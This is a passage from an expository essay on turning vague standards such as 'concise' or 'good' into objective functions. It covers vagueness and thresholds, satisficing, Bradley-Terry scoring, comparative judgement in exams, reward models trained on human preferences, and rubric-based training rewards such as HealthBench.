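A fourth option is to show answers of various lengths to competent judges, ask each "Is this concise?" and count how many say yes. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, traces the idea to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 called questions about heaps "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Borel replaced the sharp step with an S-shaped curve. In Égré's example, if the threshold for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, someone of 180 cm has a 50% chance of counting as tall, and someone of 185 cm about 84%.

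This is attractive for an objective function because the numbers come from data rather than from the builder's sense of what "half concise" would be like. The builder can also ask judges whether an answer is both concise and clear, which gives the joint figure without a rule for "and".

Diana Raffman has suggested that when people go along a series and switch from yes to no, they also become disposed to reject some cases they had just accepted, so judges should see the answers in random order. The wording of the question also matters. *Vague judgment* (2017) models the difference between "tall" and "clearly tall" as a shift in the judge's criterion, and a question about "clearly concise" would presumably get fewer yeses than one about "concise".

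An acceptance rate of 50% can mean that every judge is unsure and might answer differently tomorrow, or that half the judges firmly accept the answer and half firmly reject it. When psychologists asked whether an elevator is a vehicle, people disagreed with each other and were also inconsistent with themselves. Asking each judge twice would help to distinguish uncertainty from firm disagreement.

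The acceptance rate also leaves out how good an answer is. If every judge finds one answer just about acceptable and loves another, both score 1, so maximising the rate does not favour the one they love. The rate doesn't show whether the judges are right, either. This hardly matters for "concise", but all of them could be wrong about whether an answer is "accurate". Somebody still has to decide who is competent to judge, and "competent" is itself vague.

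The magazine also has to decide whether to print each answer. Égré points out that image classifiers require a similar decision. Someone has to choose the probability at which an image counts as a member of a category, and that choice depends partly on utility. If printing an overlong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a concise one, the magazine should print only when the probability of "concise" is above 0.9. On the straight line from the worked example, that means fewer than 210 words.

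### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The worked example assumed that the borderline region runs from exactly 200 to exactly 300 words, but nobody could justify choosing those figures over 199 or 304. The edges of the borderline region are vague too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Fine imagines Herbert, a borderline case of a bald man, and his friend James, who has slightly fewer hairs and may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

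Some philosophers think borderline borderline cases are an illusion. Raffman takes it as a sign of this that speakers don't usually talk about them. Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" for the same reason they avoid repeating "million", which is that the repetition is confusing, even though it still makes sense. The defenders seem to be right, given how hard it is to say when twilight, the borderline between day and night, begins.

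Adding ranges around 200 and 300, and then around the ends of those ranges, still produces a function with an exact value at every length. But a builder can check how much the arbitrary choice of endpoints matters. If the start of the borderline region moves from 180 to 220 words, the length that maximises the product also moves from 180 to 220, while the length that maximises the lower score moves only from about 231 to 250. Higher-order vagueness does no practical harm if the editor would be content with any of these lengths, but it does if a small change in the range changes the winning draft from B to C.

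### Satisfactory or best

We have assumed so far that the system chooses the option with the highest score. In the 1950s Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for setting a level that counts as good enough, looking at the options one at a time and taking the first that reaches it. A house seller satisfices by fixing a price in advance and accepting the first offer that meets it.

Looking for the best answer doesn't require a cut-off. The most concise answer is the shortest, so the sorites argument doesn't arise, although the shortest possible answer is empty. A satisficer does need a cut-off, but its exact position matters much less than it does for a maximiser. Suppose drafts are spread evenly between 100 and 500 words. Raising the limit from 250 to 260 changes the verdict on one draft in 40, whereas a maximiser that gains from length would make every answer ten words longer. If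 drafts are plentiful, the satisficer can also set the limit at 200 and avoid most borderline cases.

Satisficing can stop too soon. Draft A was accurate but rather dull. If it had arrived first and met the required level, the magazine would have printed it without looking at B. Simon's remedy was to let the required level rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

Satisficing is also different from maximising a function that is 1 for every satisfactory answer and 0 for the rest. That function doesn't distinguish between satisfactory answers, so the result depends on how the system searches, and an unusual search may turn up a very odd answer that happens to qualify. A person reading ordinary drafts in the order they arrive is unlikely to meet one. (A later proposal, the quantiliser, picks at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary answers.)

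### Drawing a line anyway

Vagueness alone doesn't prevent anyone from writing an objective function. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18 without supposing that people change overnight, and a magazine that wants concise answers can set a limit of 240 words. But the magazine can't claim to have discovered where conciseness ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness points out, a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. People judge a precise version of a vague word by how simple and fruitful it is and how well it preserves existing usage. So the magazine can usefully judge its limit by whether it gets answers that its readers like.

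A vague word leaves the choice of number or threshold to the machine that acts on it. If a publisher tells a language model to "be concise", for example, the model in effect chooses the length. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a paper on how language models turn words like "slightly" into numbers, warns that users can't form reliable expectations if the same word leads to different actions depending on something hidden in the system.

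"Concise" is an easy case because it has a single scale. Égré notes that "good" leaves open which qualities matter, how to weigh them and where to put the threshold. Some words are also ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which has several distinct meanings and stays vague even after someone has picked one, such as emotional harm. Words like these may not provide a complete ranking. Two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other, and two drafts could differ so that neither is clearer. A function that gives every draft a number will still rank one above the other or score them as exactly equal, and a maximiser will act on the result.

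Many comparisons are not borderline, though. The editor never doubted that B was better than A, but can't say what makes it better. Vagueness doesn't explain this inability, and no cut-off for "concise" or "clear" will reveal the reason. The editor can, however, give more judgements of the same kind.

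## Learning a standard from judgements alone

An editor who can't say what makes an answer good can still judge which of two answers is better. With enough of these comparisons, a statistician can work out a score for each answer without anyone stating the standard. Psychologists have done this since the 1920s, and much the same mathematics now helps to train language models.

### From comparisons to scores

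In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no natural unit, such as attitudes. He supposed that an object's felt quality varies around a typical value each time a person considers it, following a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever of two objects feels better at that moment. The closer two objects are in quality, the more often the verdict will change from one occasion to the next, so the frequency with which a judge picks one over the other indicates how far apart they are.

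Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a more convenient version in 1952. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, because the odds that A wins are eᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1.

Suppose the magazine has a new question, "Why is the sky blue?", and three new answers, A, B and C. Over several months the editor compares each pair ten times, mixed in with other work so that earlier verdicts are hard to remember. The editor prefers A to B 8 times out of 10 (odds of 4 to 1) and B to C 7 times out of 10 (odds of 7 to 3). In this model odds multiply along a chain, so the odds that A beats C should be 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, and A should win about 90% of the time. (Thurstone's bell curves give 91%.) Setting C's score to 0 gives B a score of 0.85 and A a score of 2.23,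 without anyone having said what makes a good explanation.

But suppose the editor prefers A to C in only 4 of 10 trials. The scores that best fit all thirty verdicts put B and C level, with A slightly ahead. They predict 6 wins for A over B, 5 for B over C and 6 for A over C, but the actual counts were 8, 7 and 4. If the model were correct, a misfit this large would occur about one time in 40. It may be due to chance, and more trials would help to settle that. If the pattern persists, a single hidden score doesn't describe this editor's judgements, perhaps because the editor is using several criteria that rank A, B and C differently.

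Even when the model fits, comparisons alone don't show whether any answer is good enough. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the best of three terrible answers still ranks first. One remedy is to include an answer that the editor considers only just printable and see which others the editor prefers to it.

### Models that outpredict their experts

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a fitted standard can be more accurate than the judge it imitates. Each of 29 clinicians rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician they imitated. The typical improvement was small, from a correlation of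 0.28 to one of 0.31, but it carried over to new patients. Models built from a seventh of the cases and tested on the rest were still more accurate than the clinician 79% of the time.

A weighted sum misses any insight that a sum can't express, but it also removes the random error of a tired or bored clinician, and here the gain was bigger than the loss. Averaging several judges reduces random error too. The average of all 29 clinicians reached 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Neither method removes a mistake that all the judges share.

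Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the judges' weights contributed anything. He compared models of judges with models that used random or equal weights. The random-weight and equal-weight models used human knowledge only to choose the variables and the direction in which each one counts. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

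| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

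Equal weights did better every time, so the experts' skill seems to lie much more in knowing what to look at than in combining it. Dawes knew of one published case in which experts did better than the models of them. In it, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models 72%, but when Goldberg rescaled the data, most of the models did better than the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was more accurate than both, at 80%.

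These results don't transfer directly to the magazine. A diagnosis or a grade exists apart from the judge, so a model can be more accurate than the judge about it. If the target is the editor's own taste, a model can be more consistent than the editor but not more accurate. Also, somebody had already described each patient with 11 numbers, and nobody has a similar set of measures for good explanations.

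### Exams without mark schemes

Judges can compare two answers without a list of criteria. In the 1990s and 2000s Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, developed Thurstone's idea into comparative judgement, an alternative to marking. A lenient examiner might consider two essays thorough and a strict one might consider neither thorough, but they can still agree on which is more thorough, so how strict each examiner is doesn't affect the comparison.

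*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial with 357 portfolios of schoolchildren's design work. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The adaptive software paired portfolios with similar scores so far, because a comparison with an obvious winner provides little information. The reported reliability was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

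Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. The usual formula subtracts the average squared error from the variance of the scores, then divides by that variance. The portfolio scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives (9 − 0.45)/9, or 0.95.

Adaptive pairing inflates this reliability figure. In a simulation reported in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) obtained values above 0.8 from random data. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by chance is then paired with other early winners, and it can keep its high score by winning half of those comparisons. It is rarely compared with the early losers, though such comparisons might have shown that it was no better than they were.

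The same thing happened with real English essays. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) found that the reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but only 0.82 when every essay in a subset was compared with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Kimbell describes another case, in which two panels ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The formula gave a reliability of 0.95, but the panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64.

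The critics largely won this dispute. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one software company made its pairing less adaptive and the largest platform stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The method itself still looks fairly reliable. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), Kinnear, Jones and Davies recalculated reliability for 101 sets of comparisons and found a median of 0.91 by the usual formula. When they split the judges at random into two groups and correlated the groups' scores, the median was 0.79. The second figure somewhat underestimates reliability, because each group supplies only half the data, but it is easier to interpret.

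The benefit of comparative judgement seems to come from collecting many judgements and correcting for harsh and lenient judges, and may not depend on pairing. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, converted the ordinary marks that 17 examiners had given to 150 essays into imitation comparisons, by checking which of two essays the same examiner had marked higher. The resulting scores predicted the students' other English results about as well as real comparisons did. Real comparisons took about as much examiner time as marking every essay three times, but predicted only as well as marking it twice. The study covered only one exam paper, but it suggests that an editor who finds marks out of ten more natural needn't switch to pairs.

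Scores can be highly reliable even when the judges are rewarding the wrong thing. Benton and Gallacher quote an earlier study of spoken English tests, in which candidates' looks and nationality partly influenced the comparisons. A very reliable score could still reflect that influence.

### Reward models

Comparative judgement scores only the essays that somebody has read. The magazine needs to score thousands of answers without anyone reading them, so it needs a function that computes a score from the text. A reward model is a neural network that does this. Its developers train it so that its scores predict which answers people prefer.

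Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how to do this for software agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. For a language model the procedure goes like this:

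1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses between them.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the person would choose as they did.
3. The training program applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the reward model gave the chosen answer an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.22. If it gave 20%, the penalty is 1.61. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of choices.
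4. The developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They can then collect choices between the new answers and repeat the cycle.

The third step replaces the list of scores in Thurstone's idea with a network. The network can score an answer that no person has seen, as the editor's publisher wanted.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the case for expecting this to work. They note that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and they make two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from examples, much as networks learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The second is that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The editor who could pick the best draft on dreams but might have struggled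 to write it fits the second assumption well. The first is less certain, and experiments on writing have tested it fairly directly.

### Learned judges of writing and research

*LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the preferences. The best Bradley-Terry model agreed with the human preference on 78% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On newly generated stories, agreement fell to about 60%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a model that critiques both texts before choosing, compared with about 78% for the best Bradley-Terry type models and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from early 2025.

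Whether 78% is good depends on how much readers agree with one another. If readers split 7 to 3 on every pair, two random readers agree only 58% of the time, and a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random reader 70% of the time. A learned judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be far below 100%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a more worrying result from testing learned judges on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and about the same length, so they differed only in subjective quality. The judges' accuracy was 42 percentage points lower under these conditions. The paper concludes that preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. If that is right, a reward model could reject an inaccurate answer about the sky but help little in choosing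 between two accurate ones, where the editor's taste matters most.

Some researchers have collected judgements from experts instead of Reddit voters, who aren't professional editors. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) asked nine professional writers to rank texts and checked its reward model against their rankings. When the researchers applied experts' edits to a draft a few at a time, the model's score rose gradually, as it should. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) built a test of 500 pairs of stories from screenwriters' choices and had them write down their reasons. Expert judgements provide a more informative test than agreement with another model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a learned evaluator as its reference for writing quality, and warns that agreement with it wouldn't establish quality as humans judge it.

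Even experts barely agree when judging research ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found a kappa of 0.047 among 48 management experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that matched any one of these experts with high accuracy would have learned that person's quirks. The researchers instead trained models on publication records, which improved performance in all 24 combinations of model and field. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) similarly used 720,341 pairs of papers, treating the more cited paper in each pair as better. Both approaches collect far more judgements than a panel could provide, but they measure success with journals or other authors. A paper can attract citations just because its topic is fashionable.

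### Do preferences leave out too much?

Some critics think the problem lies in preferences themselves, and that more data won't fix it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference only orders two options. It omits the reasons for the ordering, and without those it is hard to predict what a person would want in a new situation. Suppose that every answer the editor has chosen so far both admits what scientists don't know and avoids jargon. These choices are equally consistent with an editor who cares about honesty and one who cares about plain language. The two editors would disagree about an honest answer full of jargon, but the data contain no such case.

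One reply to the objection is that a model can often predict well without the right reasons. Dawes's random weights reflected nobody's reasons, yet they predicted about as well as models of the judges. But his models were tested on new cases of a familiar kind, with the same variables, and the objection is about unfamiliar cases. The drop from 78% to 60% in *LitBench* is the kind of result we would expect if the objection is right, though a change in the kind of story could also explain it.

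A better reply is that a reward model built on a language model has already learned a lot about how people use words like "honest" and "funny". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many such words. So the network may well have both honesty and plain language available as possible reasons for the editor's choices, but those choices still won't determine which one it should use. Having the editor judge an honest answer full of jargon would help, and so would asking the editor for a reason, as the screenwriters' test did. Other researchers try to extract written principles from the preferences afterwards.

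Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may be incomparable. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If the two options were equal, an extra ten dollars a year in one of them would make it the better option, but most people would still be unable to choose. A single score can't represent this, because even a small increase breaks a tie. The 2017 procedure hides such cases by dropping pairs that people can't compare, and the reward model then ranks them anyway.

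A magazine has to print something, so it can reasonably use a ranking. An editor who can't rank a funny answer and a thorough one can toss a coin, and readers won't be much worse off. This reasoning is less convincing when the system is making choices about other people's lives, where a tie or a warning would be more honest than a false ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Answering readers' questions in a magazine is probably one such task. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose aiming instead for the standards that the people affected agree a good assistant should meet.

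### When judgements beat written criteria

Learning from judgements works best when judges agree but can't explain their judgements, as with the mathematicians' rankings of proofs. It also needs many judgements, and new answers must resemble those already judged.

When judgements are scarce, a short list of criteria is usually better. Dawes notes that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 observations per variable before they do better on new cases than equal weights. An editor with eight measurable criteria would therefore need at least 120 to 160 judgements, and a network that reads raw text will typically need many more.

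Criteria can also be better than overall judgements when experts see the right features but combine them badly. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features they had recorded did predict survival. A reward model trained on the overall ratings would have learned to imitate judgements that were almost useless for predicting survival.

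A writer whose draft the magazine rejects will want to know what to fix. A reward model can score the draft 1.2 points below the weakest printable answer, but the writer can't tell from the score whether the problem is the third paragraph or the jokes.

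## Writing a standard down as explicit criteria

A list of criteria can show the rejected writer what to fix, for example that the draft presents a guess as a fact. Examiners call such a list a rubric, and they usually give each criterion a weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a rubric as making an implicit standard explicit enough for different graders to apply the same way. The editor, who could only say that draft B "just seems right", probably can't write a rubric from scratch.

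### From examples to a score

It is easier to start from example answers than from a definition. The builder collects good and bad answers and asks the judge what separates them, much as researchers found the nurses' cues by asking them about particular infants. An editor who can't define a good explanation may still easily point out that draft C presents a guess about memory as settled science.

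In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wrote explicit criteria for a model that rewrites search queries at the investment company Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewrites, chosen to include successes and failures, and explained each grade. Four points recurred in their explanations, including whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the original question, and these became the criteria.

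A language model can also draw up criteria by comparing answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had small models write answers of varying quality to an instruction, then asked a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail. They also generated checklists from the instruction alone. When they compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions, the checklists based on answers scored higher on coverage (82 against 74) and on keeping to one property per item (90 against 68). GPT-4o, which judged a larger set, rated their coverage slightly lower but still rated them better overall.

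The next step is to split compound criteria. "Accurate and easy to follow" gives a grader no good way to score an answer that is accurate but baffling. Suppose the editor's comments on the dream drafts lead to three desired properties and one fault, and the editor weights them by importance:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Describes the main theories accurately | 5 |
| Uses the theories to work on a puzzle | 3 |
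| Is easy for a non-scientist to follow | 2 |
| Fault: presents a guess as an established fact | 4 |

The usual score is

(weights of desired properties present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all the weights, ignoring any minus signs)

Draft A is accurate and easy to follow and avoids the fault, but it has no puzzle, so it scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. Draft B has all three properties and avoids the fault, so it scores 1.

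Draft C is harder to score. It is easy to follow but commits the fault. If the grader accepts its account of the theories as accurate, it scores 7/14, or 0.5. If the grader thinks that overconfidence also makes the account inaccurate, it scores 2/14, or 0.14. It then loses nine of the fourteen points for a single failing, because two criteria overlap. A blank page gets 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the fault, which is twice Draft C's lower score.

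Some rubrics instead subtract points for faults and divide by the total points available for desired properties alone. Draft A then scores 7/10, the blank page 0 and the harshly graded draft C −0.2. The ranking is the same, since each new score is 1.4 times the old one minus 0.4, although the new scores look more sensible. A builder who wants C to beat a blank page has to change the criteria or make some of them compulsory.

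Items with negative weights also need careful wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a sample rubric for a chemistry question in *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which one item begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume" and has a weight of −1. A program that added the weight whenever an answer met the item would penalise answers for avoiding the mistake. In their training runs, they prevented this by wording faults as things to avoid and giving them positive weights.

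Ordinary code is best for grading anything countable, such as a word limit, and a language model can grade the rest. Viswanathan and colleagues had their model score each item 25 times, averaged the scores, and combined the average with the result from code where they had one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both a model and code to grade a single criterion. The model finds the relevant value in the answer, such as a time, and code compares it with the correct value. The model is never given the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading the answer.

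Finally, the builder checks the scores against overall judgements, preferably ones not used to write the criteria. If the rubric scores A above B but the editor prefers B, a criterion is missing, a weight is wrong or the grader has misread something. Bansal and colleagues ran a check of this kind before training, because a model trained on a bad rubric will learn whatever the rubric mistakenly rewards.

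### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large rubric written by experts. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and the language model GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets it.

Researchers have measured the grader's agreement with physicians using macro-F1, which combines accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the physicians' agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the data and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B instead, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against each other.

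So replacing a physician with a model loses little agreement, at least on the criteria tested. But the physicians graded only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, and most of the rubric's criteria were each written for a single conversation. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones. A grader that agrees with physicians on the general criteria might therefore still be wrong on the specific ones.

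The physicians' own score is also rather low, for reasons that are not fully understood. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, even after accounting for which physician judged which criterion. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of this variation could reflect inconsistency by individual physicians rather than disagreement between them.

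A rubric written by experts can still be hard to apply. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for defects in HealthBench Professional, a related test. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria as compound, meaning that they combine several requirements, and 65.4% as "misaligned or rigid". The second figure is so high that the model may have flagged too many. Compound criteria do distort scores, though. An answer that meets half of a six-point requirement gets nothing if the grader insists on all of it, but three points if the rubric's builder splits it into two equal criteria. When a compound criterion describes a fault, splitting it can lower the score instead, because the grader can then deduct points for half the fault.

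### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric can replace the reward model in training. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, the language model writes 16 answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the above-average answers more likely. The program uses only how far each score is above or below the group's average, relative to the spread of the scores. The two formulas above would therefore train a model identically, even though one gives draft A 0.79 and the other gives it 0.7.

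Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions in medicine and science. As a baseline, they used a grader that marked each answer out of ten without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them, but the multiple-choice test doesn't have that problem.

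A further experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench questions held back for testing, helps to show where the gain came from. A model trained on plain marks out of ten scored 23.9%. Giving the grader a good reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a language model wrote from the reference answers raised it to 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' own rubrics (34.8%). Rubrics that the language model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues count this as a significant improvement on 31.7%, but such a small gap could easily be noise. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing what a good answer contains, and the rubric adds a few points.

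Gunjal and colleagues' best method overall showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten, instead of using the weighted sum. The weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer lost points, but they found fixed weights hard to tune.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with reward models. They wrote checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answers that scored higher on them. They repeated the training with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and again with the same grader but no checklist. Higher scores in the table are better.

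| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Grader without checklist | Grader with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that writing criteria down helps, because the grader is the same and only the checklist differs. The comparison with reward models is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Checklists did better on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer does the specific things the instruction asked for. The Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, which compares answers as a whole. Reward models were also better at predicting which of two answers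 people had preferred. For the magazine, a checklist would probably be better at ensuring that an answer covers what the reader asked, while a reward model might be better at picking the answer readers enjoy.

The 2026 follow-up papers report smaller gains. Yu and colleagues trained a model on questions about images. Using rubrics instead of rewarding only the final answer raised its average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Bansal and colleagues improved document search by up to 6% on a standard measure of how well it places the right document in the top three results.

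Bansal and colleagues also explain why partial credit helps. Suppose a model succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, all eight answers get 0 about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the program learns nothing from them. A rubric can still reward the answer that came closest. In their training, the scores within a group differed in 44% of cases with a graded reward and in only 6.5% with a pass-or-fail one. The graded reward combined the experts' rubric with an automatic measure of search results, so the difference can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

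The exact weights may not matter much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. This resembles Dawes's finding that experts contribute more by choosing the variables than by weighting them.

Removing the listed faults made no difference either, though in this case perhaps because a language model had written them, and it is hard to guess in advance how answers will go wrong. When all the good models cover the main points, their faults distinguish them. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical tests with expert-written rubrics in which penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the difference between the leading models.

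There is less evidence that rubrics make a grader agree with experts about fine distinctions. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped graders of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and helped small graders most. But the researchers created the worse answer in each pair by altering an approved one. The test therefore shows that rubrics help graders notice planted defects, which is easier than choosing between two sound answers.

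### Principles inferred from choices

If the editor has already made hundreds of choices, a program can try to work out the criteria behind them. Chen and colleagues describe several methods that compare the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and write down what distinguishes them. Other methods begin with a short rubric and revise it wherever its scores disagree with people's. In one study, even a minimal starting rubric matched handwritten rubrics after revision.

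In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) search for principles more systematically. An expert drafts the first set, and a language model proposes additions, deletions and changes. Another model uses each new version to judge about 2,000 pairs of answers that people have already judged. The versions whose judgements most often match people's go on to the next round. The model proposing the changes is given only the overall agreement score, not the pairs, which makes it harder to fit the principles to chance patterns in the data. The resulting system did better than ordinary reward models on four tests of predicting preferences.

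The main advantage of an inferred principle is that people can read it and correct it. Suppose an editor's choices fit both a preference for honesty and a preference for plain language. The program might write "prefers answers without jargon", and the editor could reply that jargon is fine and that they chose those answers for their honesty.

However, a principle can agree with past choices without having been the reason for them. The editor's reply isn't conclusive either, because people may prefer to believe they were rewarding honesty. It is therefore still worth testing the principle on a new case.

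### Sadler's objection

D. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of educational assessment, argued that no list of criteria fixed in advance can capture everything that matters in judging quality. In a 1989 paper, he distinguished manifest criteria, which a judge is consciously applying, from latent ones, which stay in the background until something in the work makes them relevant. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), he described how teachers who mark with a rubric sometimes find that an essay that strikes them as brilliant doesn't get an outstanding total. They also sometimes notice something important that isn't on the rubric, and must either ignore it or count it under another heading.

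Suppose draft D explains the theories accurately, works on a puzzle, is easy to follow and never presents a guess as a fact, so it scores 1. But its main example is a child's nightmares, and it makes fun of the child. The editor rejects it immediately. The editor's standard always ruled out mocking children, but it would have been strange to put that in the rubric before anyone had written draft D. The editor can add it now, but draft E may have another fault the rubric doesn't cover.

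Adding "is not offensive in any way" would deal with draft D, but the grader would still have to decide what is offensive. Broader criteria depend more on the tacit judgement that the rubric was meant to replace. Sadler recommended judging the work as a whole first, then using whatever criteria are relevant to explain the judgement.

One reply is that the criteria can differ from question to question. Gunjal and colleagues found that training a model with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than training it with criteria written for each question. This was because the generic list missed what particular questions required and how answers to them usually fail.

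This is a good reply to the complaint that rubrics are too general, but it only partly answers Sadler, who was concerned with differences between answers to the same question. Draft D would have passed even a rubric written for "Why do we dream?". Some newer methods come closer to answering him. Viswanathan and colleagues write a checklist after looking at sample answers, and Jia and colleagues generate new criteria for every pair of answers, based on how the two differ. Other researchers revise the rubric during training. In effect, these methods let relevant criteria emerge from the work. But they rely on a language model to notice those criteria, and with thousands of pairs the editor will never read most of what it produces.

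Sadler seems to be right that a rubric can't be complete, but an incomplete rubric can be useful. The physicians' criteria surely left things out, yet models trained on them still improved. The omissions matter more when a system searches widely, because it is then more likely to produce something like draft D.

### Rules and general values

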